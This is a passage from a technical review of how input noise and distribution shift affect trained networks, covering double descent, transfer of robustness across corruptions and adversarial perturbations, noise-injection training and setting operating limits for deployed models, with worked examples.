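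Sparse coding searches separately for the smallest set of concepts that together reproduce each input's activations, rather than using a fixed encoder. In the example, it would set B to zero because A alone explains the reading. The search takes more computation than a single pass through an encoder. In simulations where the true concepts were known, *Stop Probing, Start Coding* found that sparse coding recovered them under superposition, while sparse autoencoders did not.

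The shift in those simulations was a new combination of familiar concepts. The training data included concept 1 with concept 2, and concept 2 with concept 3, but never 1 with 3. The answer depended only on concept 1. Since concept 2 always accompanied concept 1 in training, a classifier could get good results by relying on concept 2 instead, but would fail on the new combination. The simulations support the explanation, but they cannot confirm it for real language models, because nobody knows their true concepts.

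A latent that fails as a probe may still help detect distribution shift. The living-room latent stopped activating on French text, which made it useless for finding living rooms there but would have been a sign that the prompts had changed. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) finds that sparse autoencoders can detect small changes in prompts, and that such changes can lower a language model's scores on standard benchmarks. The paper's measures apply to individual prompts, so developers can also use them to choose examples for further training.

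## What happens when shift and noise occur together, and does network size matter?

Most tests of trained networks change one thing at a time. Levene and Harris, for example, vary the noise scale but never shift the data. *Reconstructing the Hamiltonian from the local density of states using neural networks* (2025) tests noise and shift separately. Its networks infer the equation that governs a quantum system from a map of the states available at each point. One network's loss stayed below 0.1 with noise of about 20 per cent of the average signal. The paper also notes that a real system's noise level and its other parameters may all be unknown, in which case noise and shift would occur together. A cooling unit's thermometer is no less noisy during a heat wave, so an engineer needs to know whether the errors from noise and shift simply add.

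### A grid of shift and noise

To find out, the engineer can run the same fixed network at every combination of shift strength δ and noise scale σ. The results form a grid, with one row for each δ and one column for each σ. If E(δ, σ) is the MSE in a cell, the interaction is

E(δ, σ) − E(δ, 0) − E(0, σ) + E(0, 0)

An interaction of zero means that shift and noise together do as much harm as the sum of their separate effects. A positive interaction means that they do more.

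The table gives the corners of the grid for two networks with one input each. The inputs come from N(δ, 1), with δ either 0 or 2, and the noise has a σ of 0 or 0.5.

| Network | True relation | Neither | Shift only | Noise only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) = 1.6x | y = 2x | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.44 | 0 |
| f(x) = x² | y = x² | 0 | 0 | 1.19 | 5.19 | 4 |

The linear network has the same slope everywhere, so noise adds 1.6² × 0.5² = 0.64 to its MSE wherever the inputs are. The quadratic network matches the target exactly, so a shift alone adds no error. But its slope at x is 2x, which is steeper at the shifted inputs, so noise adds more than four times as much to its MSE there. Testing shift and noise separately would suggest an MSE of 1.19 for the quadratic network when both are present, but the actual MSE is 5.19.

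Noise can also add less error after a shift. Suppose the cooling unit's network levels off at 30 °C because its training data included no hotter days. At 38 °C it outputs 14 kW, while the unit draws 17.2 kW. Noise of 1 °C, which adds 0.16 kW² to the mean squared error at 20 °C, adds almost nothing at 38 °C because the network's output no longer changes with temperature. The interaction is therefore negative, although the shift alone causes an error of 3.2 kW.

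Curvature can have a similar effect. The curvature term in the small-noise expansion tends to cancel over familiar data. After a shift, the residuals may all have the same sign, so the term may no longer cancel and can make noise raise or lower the error.

The engineer should calculate the interaction from differences in error rather than ratios. Noise adds 0.64 to the linear network's error on both familiar and shifted inputs, but this multiplies the error by 5 on familiar inputs and by only 1.8 on shifted ones. A robustness curve that divided each row by its own first value would therefore make it look as if the shift had made the network more robust to noise.

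### One theory for denoising and regression

Kausik, Srivastava and Sonthalia (2023), in *Double Descent and Overfitting under Noisy Inputs and Distribution Shift*, work out the error of a linear network when its test data are both noisy and shifted. The network is a matrix W that multiplies the input. In training it receives N noisy inputs, each with d numbers, and learns to output the correct targets. The same formulas cover denoising, where the target is the clean input, and regression, where the target is a single number that depends linearly on the clean input.

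For a trained network, the expected test error splits into two parts:

error = (1/N_tst) ‖Y_tst − W X_tst‖² + η²_tst ‖W‖²/d

X_tst contains the clean test inputs, one per column, Y_tst contains their targets, and N_tst is the number of test examples. The squared double bars mean the sum of the squared entries of a matrix. η²_tst is the expected squared length of the noise on one test input, so the noise on each of the input's d features has variance η²_tst/d, which is σ² if all the features share one scale.

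The first part is the error on clean test data, so it contains the whole effect of the shift. The second part depends only on the weights and the amount of noise. Shift and noise therefore never interact in a linear network, however many inputs and outputs it has. In the 100-sensor example, the projection has ‖W‖² = 10 and η²_tst = 100σ², so the second part is 10σ², as found earlier.

Kausik and colleagues also limit how much a shift can change the error. They assume that the clean training and test data lie in the same r-dimensional space, as the 100 sensor readings lie in a space of ten dimensions. For two test distributions with means μ₁ and μ₂ and covariances Σ₁ and Σ₂, the average errors G₁ and G₂ satisfy

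|G₂ − G₁| ≤ K × ‖Σ₂ − Σ₁ + μ₂μ₂ᵀ − μ₁μ₁ᵀ‖

apart from a remainder that shrinks faster than 1/N. When N is larger than d, the constant is

K = b² η⁴_trn r / (s²d/N + η²_trn)²

Here η²_trn is the expected squared length of the noise on one training input. The number b is the largest factor by which the true relation can stretch an input, which is 1 for a denoiser. The number s² is the total squared length of the clean training data along the direction they cover least. A shift can do little harm if the training data cover every direction well compared with the training noise.

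Suppose the 100-sensor denoiser was trained on 200 examples with noise σ = 0.1, and the clean data have a variance of 1 along each of the ten directions. Then s² is 200, η²_trn is 1 and K is about 0.001. Moving the mean by two standard deviations along one direction makes the matrix term 4, so the shift can change the error by at most about 0.004. If the training noise is σ = 1 instead, K is 2.5 and the shift can change the error by at most 10. The actual increase is about 1, because the denoiser halves the signal.

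The limit depends only on means and covariances because a linear network's squared error is a quadratic function of the input. It would not hold for a nonlinear network, whose error can also depend on other properties of the input distribution.

### Why the error peaks when d is close to N

A linear network has d weights for each output, so the ratio c = d/N compares the number of weights with the number of training examples. In many cases the error follows a pattern called double descent as c grows: it falls as the network becomes more flexible, rises to a peak as the network starts to fit the noise, and then falls again.

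In the linear network the peak is at c = 1, and it comes from the part of the error that depends on ‖W‖². Noise in the training inputs normally discourages large weights, as Bishop showed in his analysis of training with noise. But in a finite training set, the amount of noise varies by direction. For c below 1, the noise variance in the least noisy direction is roughly (1 − √c)² of the average, which is 25 per cent at c = 0.25 and 1 per cent at c = 0.81. Near c = 1 some directions have almost no training noise, so the noise barely discourages large weights along them. Test inputs do have noise in those directions, and the large weights amplify it.

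When d is greater than N, the network can fit every noisy training example exactly in many ways. The theory assumes that training finds the fit with the smallest weights. As d increases further, more fits become possible and the smallest weights among them get smaller, so the error falls again.

To measure the cost of fitting the training noise, Kausik and colleagues compare the trained network with an ideal one that minimises the training error averaged over all possible noise. With a strong enough signal and c below 1, the trained network's error approaches 1/(1 − c) times the ideal network's error as d and N grow. Subtracting 1 gives the relative excess:

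1/(1 − c) − 1 = c/(1 − c)

The excess is 0.11 at c = 0.1, 1 at c = 0.5, and 9 at c = 0.9. An excess of 9 means the error is ten times the ideal network's.

In the 100-sensor example with σ = 0.1, the ideal denoiser's error is about 0.1. A denoiser trained on 200 examples has an error of about 0.2, and one trained on 111 examples has an error of about 1. The noise has an expected squared length of 1, so the denoiser trained on 111 examples would be no better than leaving the readings alone.

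For c above 1, the excess is 1/(c − 1) if the signal grows more slowly than the noise as examples are added. If the signal grows as fast as the noise, the formula gains a constant, which Kausik and colleagues believe comes from their method of proof. Overfitting therefore becomes harmless only when c is very small or, when the signal grows more slowly than the noise, very large.

Developers who create more training data by adding fresh noise to the same images can therefore make the excess much larger if they add only a little. Suppose they have 1,000 images of 3,072 numbers each, so c is about 3.1 and the excess is about 0.5. Using each image three times gives 3,000 examples, which brings c close to 1 and raises the excess to about 40. Using each image ten times reduces it to about 0.4.

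Kausik and colleagues found that choosing the best amount of training noise does not remove the peak. Ridge regularisation, a direct penalty on large weights, might remove it, since *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data* (2026) describes earlier theory in which the peak appears when this penalty is small.

### Tests on three sets of images

Kausik and colleagues trained linear denoisers on CIFAR images and tested them on other CIFAR images, on STL10 (another collection of photographs), and on SVHN (pictures of house numbers). The image size fixed d, so they changed c by varying the number of training images. Each result is an average over at least 200 trials.

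To make the data fit the theory, the main test used only the part of each image that lay in a space of 25, 50, 100 or 150 dimensions, chosen using the training images. The theory's predictions were then within 1 per cent of the measured error on average. The error peaked near c = 1 on all three test sets, as the theory implies, because the peak comes from the noise part of the error, which does not depend on the test images. Regression networks with a single output gave similar results.

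For the full test images, the measured errors still followed the predicted curves, but the gap between the two was no longer negligible. The theory requires images to lie exactly in a low-dimensional space, and real images do so only approximately. For images far outside the space, the theory gives only a range for the error, which is too wide to determine the shape of the curve.

Some other assumptions are also restrictive. When d is greater than N, the formula is informative only if the average squared length of a training input shrinks as more examples are added, which seems unlikely for real measurements. The network is also linear, so the experiments cannot show how shift and noise interact when the slope varies with the input.

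Kausik and colleagues also extended the theory to concept shift and tested it on a classification problem with three clusters of points whose centres moved. The theory predicted the MSE, which again peaked, but accuracy did not always drop at the peak.

### Nonlinear autoencoders

Rahimi, Refael and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Multiple Descents in Unsupervised Autoencoders*, looked for double descent in ordinary autoencoders, which are not trained to remove noise. They first proved that it does not occur in linear autoencoders given enough training data. In that case, enlarging the bottleneck, the network's narrowest layer, never raises the error on clean data, and enlarging the other layers has no effect. This fits the theory for denoisers, since a projection onto k directions has ‖W‖² = k however few examples it learned from, so a shortage of data cannot make its weights larger.

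For the nonlinear networks, the researchers generated examples with 50 features from 20 hidden causes. They then contaminated the training data in several ways:

- They added noise to every feature of some examples, varying the share of examples and the strength of the noise.
- They made the same features noisy in every example, as faulty instruments would.
- They replaced some examples with random outliers.

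The domain shift changed how the hidden causes determine the features in the test data and left the training data unchanged. This changes the correlations between features but not the average input, so it is not a biased shift in the sense used here.

The networks had one hidden layer on each side of the bottleneck. In one experiment, the researchers trained 12,500 networks, covering every combination of 125 hidden-layer sizes from 4 to 500 units, ten proportions of noisy examples and ten random seeds. With enough noise, the error on clean test data fell as the hidden layers grew, rose to a peak once they were wider than the bottleneck, and then fell again. Increasing the bottleneck size or the proportion of noisy examples moved the peak to larger networks. On measurements of gene activity in single cells, the error sometimes had two peaks. In other cases it began to rise again in the largest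 networks, a pattern the researchers call "final ascent".

The peaks appeared only when the training data were severely contaminated. In the main experiment, the noise was about 5.6 times as large as the signal, yet no peak appeared when 20 per cent or fewer of the training examples were noisy. In a related experiment with 80 per cent noisy examples, no peak appeared when the noise and signal were equally large. A developer whose training data are mostly clean may therefore never see a peak.

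Most of these experiments used clean test inputs, so the score measures how training noise damaged the network, not how the network responds to noisy inputs. Copying the input also improves the score. Rahimi and colleagues found that networks whose layers were all wider than the input reached zero error because they copied any input exactly, as the 100-number code did in the sensor example.

One experiment did add noise to the test inputs, at several levels. The researchers had trained convolutional autoencoders with 3, 5 and 60 channels on MNIST digits, half of which were very noisy. The 60-channel network produced the cleanest images and the 5-channel network the noisiest. The 3-channel network removed more noise than the 5-channel one but distorted some details. The researchers think the 5-channel network used its capacity to memorise the training noise, while the 60-channel network had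 enough capacity to learn the digits as well.

### When larger networks adapted better

To study a real shift, Rahimi and colleagues trained autoencoders on 5,000 cells from one set of gene measurements and tested them on four other sets from different laboratories and methods. Each cell had 1,000 features. The largest networks reconstructed the new cells better than middle-sized ones.

A score based on each cell's ten nearest neighbours measured whether the networks gave similar codes to cells from different sets. A score of 1 means the sets are completely separate, and lower scores mean they mix. The largest networks mixed the sets best, with a score of 0.75. The middle-sized networks had learned features specific to the training set and kept the sets further apart. The smallest mixed the sets better than the middle-sized networks but reconstructed even the training cells poorly.

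On the generated data, the smallest networks had the best mixing score, even though larger ones reconstructed the shifted data better. The researchers suggest that a hidden layer of only four units loses so much information that all the codes end up close together. A network that gave every cell the same code would mix the sets perfectly, but its codes couldn't distinguish one cell from another, so a good mixing score means little unless the reconstruction error is also low.

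Only the larger shifts produced a peak on the generated data. But these experiments did not vary noise and shift together in the test inputs, so they do not show how the two interact in a nonlinear autoencoder.

### Why size alone does not predict robustness

The same network can be on either side of a peak in error, depending on its training data. In one experiment with noise in 70 per cent of the examples, Rahimi and colleagues found a range of network sizes for which training on 10,000 examples gave a higher error than training on 5,000. The extra data had moved the peak to larger networks. A comparison of two network sizes on one training set might therefore give the opposite result on a larger training set.

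The arrangement of the weights also affects the error. *Impact of Bottleneck Layers and Skip Connections* (Ham, Fleissner and Ghoshdastidar, 2025) extends the linear theory to denoising autoencoders with a code of k numbers. A longer code preserves more of the signal but also lets through more noise. The best k therefore depends on d/N, and a short code can be better near the peak. If d and k grow together, the error can have a second peak.

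Ham and colleagues also studied a skip connection, which adds the input directly to the output so that the rest of the network only has to learn the noise to subtract. This made the peak much smaller, but the error can still be high because a short code can describe only a little of the noise. The largest term in their formula is η²_tst(1 − k/d). With d = 3,072 inputs and a code of k = 50 numbers, this term is 98 per cent of the original noise.

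Very large networks can also appear robust because they have learned very little. In *Double descent for least-squares interpolation on contaminated data*, Werner (2026) fitted linear models to 50 training examples, using between 5 and 5,000 input features. Only 20 features affected the target. When Werner corrupted 10 to 50 per cent of the training targets by adding 100 to each, the error on clean test data peaked at 50 features and then fell steadily as the number of features grew. At 5,000 features, it was comparable to that of a model of the same size trained on clean data.

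This is limited evidence for large models, because a model trained on 50 examples with 5,000 independent features can recover only about 1 per cent of the true relation's squared length. Its predictions are therefore close to zero for most new inputs, and bad training targets can change them only slightly. When the features had an average of 5 instead of zero, the error after the peak no longer fell below that of the small models. When the training data were clean and the signal was at least twice as strong as the noise, no large model did as well as the one with 20 features.

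The best size can also depend on the task. Rahimi and colleagues trained autoencoders on descriptions of faces from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, with some unusual faces mixed in. They used the reconstruction error to pick out the unusual faces. The smallest networks did this best and the middle-sized ones worst. But the error on ordinary faces showed no double descent, so a developer who looked only at that error would not have known that the middle-sized networks were a poor choice.

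## Does a good result on one test carry over to another?

Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, which researchers score by accuracy. Classifiers that withstand Gaussian noise usually withstand similar kinds of noise and are often harder to attack. But they may do no better than other classifiers on photographs from a new source, and some do much worse on foggy images.

In linear regression networks, the result of a noise test carries over to the most harmful perturbation of a given length, but not to sensor bias. Networks with weights of (3, 4), (3, −4) and (5, 0) match in their sensitivity to noise and in their sensitivity to that perturbation, because both depend only on the length of the weight vector, which is 5 in all three cases. As shown earlier, the effect of sensor bias also depends on the vector's direction. If each network fits its own data exactly and both sensors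 read 0.1 too high, the three MSEs are 0.49, 0.01 and 0.25, a difference the noise test can't detect.

### From Gaussian noise to chosen perturbations

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argued for a similar link in image classifiers. Their explanation starts with the flat decision boundary described earlier, at distance D from an image. The part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the classifier makes an error when this part exceeds D, so the error rate is

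μ = Φ(−D/σ)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. An error rate of 1 per cent means that D is 2.33σ. At σ = 0.1, the nearest error is therefore only 0.23 away. On a CIFAR-10 image, the noise itself is typically 24 times as long.

To test this on real networks, the researchers found the noise scale at which a network got 1 per cent of an image's noisy copies wrong, then searched for the nearest image that the network got wrong. For most CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images, the distance to that image was close to the linear prediction.

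They also applied a theorem that holds for every classifier, linear or not. If the error rate in Gaussian noise is μ, and μ is below one half, then at least half of the noisy images lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. At σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1 per cent, this distance is again 0.23. Raising it to 0.5 would require an error rate below about 3 in 10 million. A high error rate in noise therefore guarantees that many noisy images have errors nearby. But the theorem only sets a maximum distance, so a classifier that rarely fails in noise can still have an error very close to most images.

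Resistance to adversarial attack does not guarantee resistance to noise. Adversarial training, in which a network trains on inputs perturbed to do the most harm, made one MNIST digit classifier robust to small adversarial perturbations. But with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.3 added to the images, its accuracy was 78.2 per cent, compared with 96.9 per cent for an ordinary network. The robust network had apparently learned to apply a brightness threshold to each pixel, which removes the effect of small changes but not large ones.

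Noise tests can still be a quick way to expose weak defences. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that had seemed to work only because they made harmful perturbations harder to find, and none improved accuracy under Gaussian noise.

### From Gaussian noise to other corruptions

Ford and colleagues also trained networks on noisy images and tested them on the corruptions that Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced. For each training image, they drew σ at random between zero and an upper limit. The table gives percentage accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, averaged over five severity levels. The last row covers the whole benchmark except Gaussian noise.

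| Corruption | Ordinary training | Noise up to σ = 0.1 | Noise up to σ = 0.4 | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 59.3 | 91.8 | 84.6 | 82.8 |
| Impulse noise | 53.3 | 81.5 | 84.5 | 68.8 |
| JPEG compression | 77.2 | 90.0 | 82.9 | 85.4 |
| Fog | 90.4 | 71.5 | 51.8 | 72.7 |
| Reduced contrast | 92.2 | 58.9 | 41.5 | 77.0 |
| Average | 76.3 | 81.2 | 74.7 | 80.9 |

Training on Gaussian noise greatly improved accuracy on shot noise and on impulse noise, which turns random pixels black or white, but greatly reduced it in fog and at low contrast. At the lowest contrast, accuracy fell from 86 per cent to 19 per cent for the network trained on noise up to σ = 0.1. This may be because a network trained to ignore small fluctuations in brightness also ignores the faint detail left in a low-contrast image. The σ = 0.1 network still had the best average of the four, so a developer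 who looked only at the average would have missed its worst weakness.

A network's accuracy on the same noise can change when the images are stored differently, even if people can hardly see the difference. An ImageNet network trained on Gaussian noise was 57 per cent accurate at the strongest noise level when the researchers added the noise themselves, without compression. On the benchmark's public files, which have the same type and level of noise but use JPEG compression, it was 10 per cent accurate. Over all five noise levels, noise training raised accuracy by 27 points without compression and by less than 4 points with it.

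A good result at one strength of a corruption may also fail to carry over to another strength. *CNS-Bench* (2025) compares classifiers at seven levels of reduced contrast and finds that their ranking can change from one level to another. Averaging over all levels hides these changes.

### From artificial changes to natural ones

Noise, blur and simulated fog are artificial changes to existing photographs. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), Taori, Dave and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions to see whether robustness to such changes predicts robustness to new, unmodified photographs. The unmodified photographs came from datasets including ImageNetV2, a new test set collected using ImageNet's original procedure, and ObjectNet, which shows objects in a variety of scenes.

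Better classifiers tend to do better on every test, so comparing accuracies directly would make almost any two tests seem related. To remove this effect, the researchers fitted a curve to 78 ordinary classifiers that predicts accuracy on the shifted images from accuracy on the standard ones. A classifier's effective robustness is its actual accuracy on the shifted images minus this prediction. For example, if the curve predicts 68 per cent on the shifted images for a classifier with 80 per cent standard accuracy, and the classifier gets 71 per cent, its effective robustness is 3 percentage points.

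Among the classifiers that were not part of the fit, effective robustness to artificial corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. For adversarial attacks, the correlation was −0.05. These correlations are low partly because few classifiers had much effective robustness on ImageNetV2, which left little variation to predict, and partly because the corruption score averages many different changes. Some single corruptions, such as blur and brightness, were better predictors, but training on them did not make classifiers substantially more robust on ImageNetV2.

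Some gains carried over. Adversarially trained classifiers had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one set of video frames, where the test takes the worst prediction among neighbouring frames. But the ResNet-50 versions were on average 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than the same network without adversarial training, so they were worse to use despite being more consistent. The clearest success was on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of familiar objects, where combining two augmentation methods gave an effective robustness of 11.2 points.

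Training on much larger and more varied datasets helped most reliably, but the gains were small, and some classifiers trained on hundreds of times more data showed no gain. In the best case, the drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2 shrank from 8.6 to 7.5 points.

Later work has qualified these findings without overturning them. Artificial changes seem more informative when they closely imitate a particular real change. In the chest X-ray tests described earlier, results on images generated to imitate a different scanner or patient group predicted the effect of the real change well. *CNS-Bench* fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on equal parts generated and real images, which improved its accuracy on real shifted photographs without a significant loss on ordinary ones.

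Models can still rank differently on general corruption benchmarks than on natural photographs. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) compares vision transformers trained in three ways and finds that their ranking under natural shift does not hold on ImageNet-C. It includes only one network for two of the three methods, so the difference could be due to chance.

### Several shifts at once

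Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, found more transfer than Taori and colleagues had. They created shifts by controlling which images entered the training set, while the test set contained every combination of attributes equally often. In one data set, the network has to name the shape of a coloured object, and the researchers could change the training images in three ways:

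- **Spurious correlation:** almost every square is red, every ellipse yellow and every heart blue, so the colour gives away the answer.
- **Low data drift:** some colours, such as red, are rare.
- **Unseen data shift:** one colour, such as blue, never appears.

The researchers tested each shift alone, in pairs and all together, applying each one to a different attribute. For example, the object's colour could indicate its shape while one background colour was missing. Five data sets gave 165 pairs of training and test sets, and three collections of real images with natural shifts brought the total to 168. The 26 methods included several network designs, simple image augmentation, and algorithms designed to resist spurious correlations, protect rare groups or cope with unfamiliar kinds of image. They also tested ready-made vision-language models such as CLIP and GPT-4o.

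Combined shifts usually lowered accuracy more than single ones. The exception was spurious correlation, which was harder on its own than the other two shifts together, and adding them to it made almost no difference. A method that helped with one shift tended to help with the others, even if it was designed for only one. Simple augmentation did best overall. Without pretraining, a ResNet-18 averaged 62.4 per cent on the five controlled data sets, and the four augmentation methods raised this to 69.8 per cent on average.

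This result is compatible with Taori and colleagues' findings, because the two studies measured different things. Augmentation also made the ResNet-18 more accurate when there was no shift. Jeon and colleagues compared accuracies under shift without subtracting that general improvement, so a method that only produced a better classifier overall would appear to help with every shift. None of the three controlled shifts was random noise, so the study does not show whether noise robustness carries over to any of them.

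The gains carried over less well to the three real data sets. Without pretraining, the augmentation methods averaged 51.2 per cent there, against 53.9 for the plain ResNet-18. They helped only when the network started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, raising the average from 61.6 to 68.3 per cent. The vision-language models, none newer than 2024, averaged 82 per cent on the controlled data sets and 32 per cent on the real ones.

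### Attacks and misleading cues

Earlier research found that adversarial training can make a network rely more on spurious features, such as the background in a picture of a bird. The network becomes harder to attack but less accurate when the background no longer matches the bird. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) examines when this trade-off occurs.

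Their model has a core feature that always agrees with the label and a spurious feature that agrees with it in a share ζ of the training examples. They train a linear classifier, perturb the training data in the direction that most harms that classifier, and train a second classifier on the perturbed data. In the test data, the spurious feature agrees with the label only half the time.

Whether training on perturbed data raises or lowers accuracy on the balanced test depends on how the perturbation is limited. If the limit applies to its total length, accuracy tends to fall, as the earlier research would suggest. If each feature has its own limit, accuracy can rise when the spurious correlation is moderate, or when it is strong but the core feature separates the classes more easily.

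Suppose the core feature averages 2 for the positive class, and the spurious feature is about 2 when it agrees with the label and −2 when it does not. If it agrees 75% of the time (ζ = 0.75), the spurious feature averages 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 2 = 1. A perturbation of up to 0.5 per feature lowers both averages by 0.5, to 1.5 and 0.5. The spurious feature's average falls from half the core feature's average to a third of it, so the new classifier relies less on that feature.

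Now suppose ζ is 0.95 and the core feature averages only 1. The spurious feature averages 1.8, and the same perturbation reduces the core average to 0.5 and the spurious average to 1.3. The spurious average goes from 1.8 to 2.6 times the core average, and the new classifier relies more on the spurious feature.

Wang and colleagues confirmed the pattern in simulations, including some that recalculated the perturbation at every training step, as standard adversarial training does. All the experiments used linear classifiers and two artificial features. It is hard to measure how easily each feature separates the classes in real images, so a developer could not yet use the theory to predict whether adversarial training would help.

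### Noise shaped to fit the test

Adding noise inside a network can also make it more robust, but the gain depends on the direction of the noise. In *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) passed ordinary and altered versions of the training images, such as rotated ones, through a small convolutional network that classifies pictures of clothing. They recorded how the values in its second layer differed between the two versions and calculated the covariance of these differences, which describes the directions in which the alteration moves the values most. They then added Gaussian noise with that covariance to the second layer and retrained the later layers on ordinary images.

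For comparison, they trained networks with noise of equal strength in every direction and networks with no noise. The two kinds of noise had the same total variance. The table gives the mean accuracy over ten runs on altered test images.

| Alteration | No noise | Equal noise | Fitted noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| Motion blur | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| Brightness | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.84 |
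| Reduced contrast | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.49 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Elastic distortion | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

Equal noise barely changed accuracy under rotation but reduced it when the brightness changed. The reduction is unlikely to be due to chance, since the 95 per cent intervals do not overlap (0.38 to 0.49 with equal noise and 0.53 to 0.61 without).

The last column needs more caution because the researchers fitted the noise to the same type and strength of alteration they tested. The retrained layers never received a rotated image, but the noise contained information about how rotation affects the network. The accuracy of 0.63 therefore shows how much the method can help when a developer knows the change in advance.

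When the researchers fitted the noise to one alteration and tested it on another, most of the benefit disappeared. The main exceptions were similar pairs, such as Gaussian and impulse noise. Noise fitted to one adversarial attack, however, also protected against others. Noise fitted to the effects of Gaussian noise on the images worked about as well as noise fitted to an attack, which supports the link Ford and colleagues proposed.

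### Training with noise as a remedy

Training on noisy inputs most dependably improves performance on the same noise. In *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and corrupted between 0 and 100 per cent of the training images with Gaussian noise, impulse noise or blur, using ten networks for each setting. Corrupting only 5 to 10 per cent of the images substantially reduced the loss on corrupted test images and had little effect on the loss on clean ones. But they tested each network only on clean images and on the corruption it had trained on, so their results do not show whether adding Gaussian noise to 10 per cent of the training images would help with blur.

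Training a network on noisy images does not eliminate its errors on images with the same noise. One of Ford and colleagues' networks, trained with noise at σ = 0.15, correctly classified 99.9 per cent of the noisy training images but only 77.5 per cent of new images with that noise.

Stronger noise causes a larger drop in performance on clean data. In Ford and colleagues' ImageNet tests, clean accuracy was 75.9 per cent with ordinary training, 74.2 with noise of σ = 0.4 and 72.4 with σ = 0.8. Stronger internal noise also reduced clean accuracy in Preble and colleagues' experiments. In the earlier regression example, the reduced weight of 1.6 likewise worsened the fit to clean data.

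Training on noisy images may not have to lower accuracy on clean ones. Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari (2026), in *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance*, alternate between training on clean images and training on noisy ones. In their main experiments, one pass through the data in every five used noisy images. They also scale the noisy updates to 0.4 times the size of the latest clean ones, so that a noisy pass cannot change the weights too abruptly. They report that this method gives higher accuracy on clean images, corrupted images and ImageNet-R than ordinary training does. They suggest that the noisy passes help training escape poor solutions, while the clean passes stop the network from losing what it has learned about clean images.

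The gain on corrupted images comes partly from familiar noise, because the benchmarks include both Gaussian and impulse noise. ImageNet-R is a better test of transfer, since artworks are very different from noisy photographs. But augmentation had already worked unusually well on ImageNet-R in Taori and colleagues' tests, so the method might help less with other natural shifts.

Anyone who trains a network with noise therefore needs to test it on changes that were not used in training. *BIRD* (2025) trains networks on one group of corruptions and tests them on four others: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation. However, speckle noise resembles the Gaussian and shot noise used in training, and the training set also included several kinds of blur. Leaving every kind of noise, or every kind of blur, out of training would be a harder test of transfer.

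An engineer who trains a regression network, such as the cooling unit's, with noise on the temperature readings could test it on readings with a constant offset and on data from unusually hot days when the power draw was measured. If the engineer then uses the results to choose the amount of training noise, those tests are no longer independent, and the final check needs data that weren't used to make that choice.

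## What do the results imply for a deployed model?

An engineer can use a robustness curve to set an operating limit, the largest noise scale or shift strength at which a trained network is still accurate enough for its job. The limit is useful only if someone knows what conditions the network will run under and notices when they change.

### Setting an operating limit

In the earlier examples, the cooling unit's power draw usually lay exactly on a line. A real unit's draw would vary a little. If it varies around the line with a standard deviation of 0.2 kW, even the best network has a baseline MSE of 0.04 kW². The network's slope is 0.4 kW per degree, so noise of σ = 0.1, or 0.5 °C, adds (0.4 × 0.5)² = 0.04 kW² and doubles the error. As a multiple of the baseline, the robustness curve is

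relative error = 1 + (σ/0.1)²

The acceptable error depends on what people do with the predictions. If the building's manager can accept a typical error of 0.3 kW, the highest acceptable MSE is 0.09 kW², which is 2.25 times the baseline. The curve reaches 2.25 at σ = 0.112, or 0.56 °C. A thermometer with a random error of 0.8 °C would exceed this limit, while 0.3 °C would be acceptable.

A measured curve is uncertain, so the engineer should read the limit from the upper end of the error's confidence interval. If the true error could be 20 per cent higher than measured at every noise scale, the limit falls to 0.47 °C.

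In this network, sensor bias (a constant offset) adds as much error as noise with a standard deviation of the same size, so an offset on its own also has a limit of 0.56 °C. Noise or an offset of 0.5 °C is acceptable alone, with an MSE of 0.08 kW², but the two together raise the MSE to 0.12 kW², which is too high. An engineer who expects both therefore needs to set a limit on the two combined.

For covariate shift, the limit is a range of inputs. The engineer could record that the network's errors were acceptable on measured days between 5 and 30 °C and treat predictions outside that range as untested.

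### Why rare bad conditions dominate

The noise in a real system changes from day to day. Suppose electrical interference raises σ to 0.3 on 10 per cent of days, while on the other 90 per cent it is 0.05. The relative error is 10 on the bad days and 1.25 on the ordinary ones, so the average is

0.9 × 1.25 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.125

At the average noise scale of 0.075, the curve gives only 1.56. This figure is too low because the added error grows with the square of σ. Noise on the bad days is six times as strong, so it adds 36 times as much error. These days are a tenth of the total but account for 80 per cent of the error that noise adds.

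For this curve, the engineer could get the right answer by averaging σ² instead of σ. For a curve of any other shape, the safe method is to find the error under each condition and average the errors. Using the average σ can also overestimate the error if the curve levels off at strong noise, as most of Levene and Harris's fitted curves do.

The average of 2.125 is just within the manager's limit of 2.25, but on bad days the typical error is 0.63 kW, more than twice what the manager accepts. That may not matter if the predictions are used only for an annual energy estimate. If they are used to control equipment, the limit should apply to each day separately.

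The calculation also shows that reducing noise on bad days would help more than reducing it on ordinary days. Halving the noise on bad days would reduce the average relative error from 2.125 to 1.45, while halving it on ordinary days would reduce the error only to 1.96.

A short trial can miss the conditions that matter most. If σ were 1 on 1 per cent of days, perhaps because of a loose connection, and 0.05 on the rest, the average relative error would be 2.25. If the bad days occur independently, a 30-day trial has a 74 per cent chance of including none of them, in which case the measured relative error would be 1.25. Bad days that all fall in one season are even easier to miss. Maintenance records from similar equipment may give a better estimate of how often bad days occur.

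### Monitoring without targets

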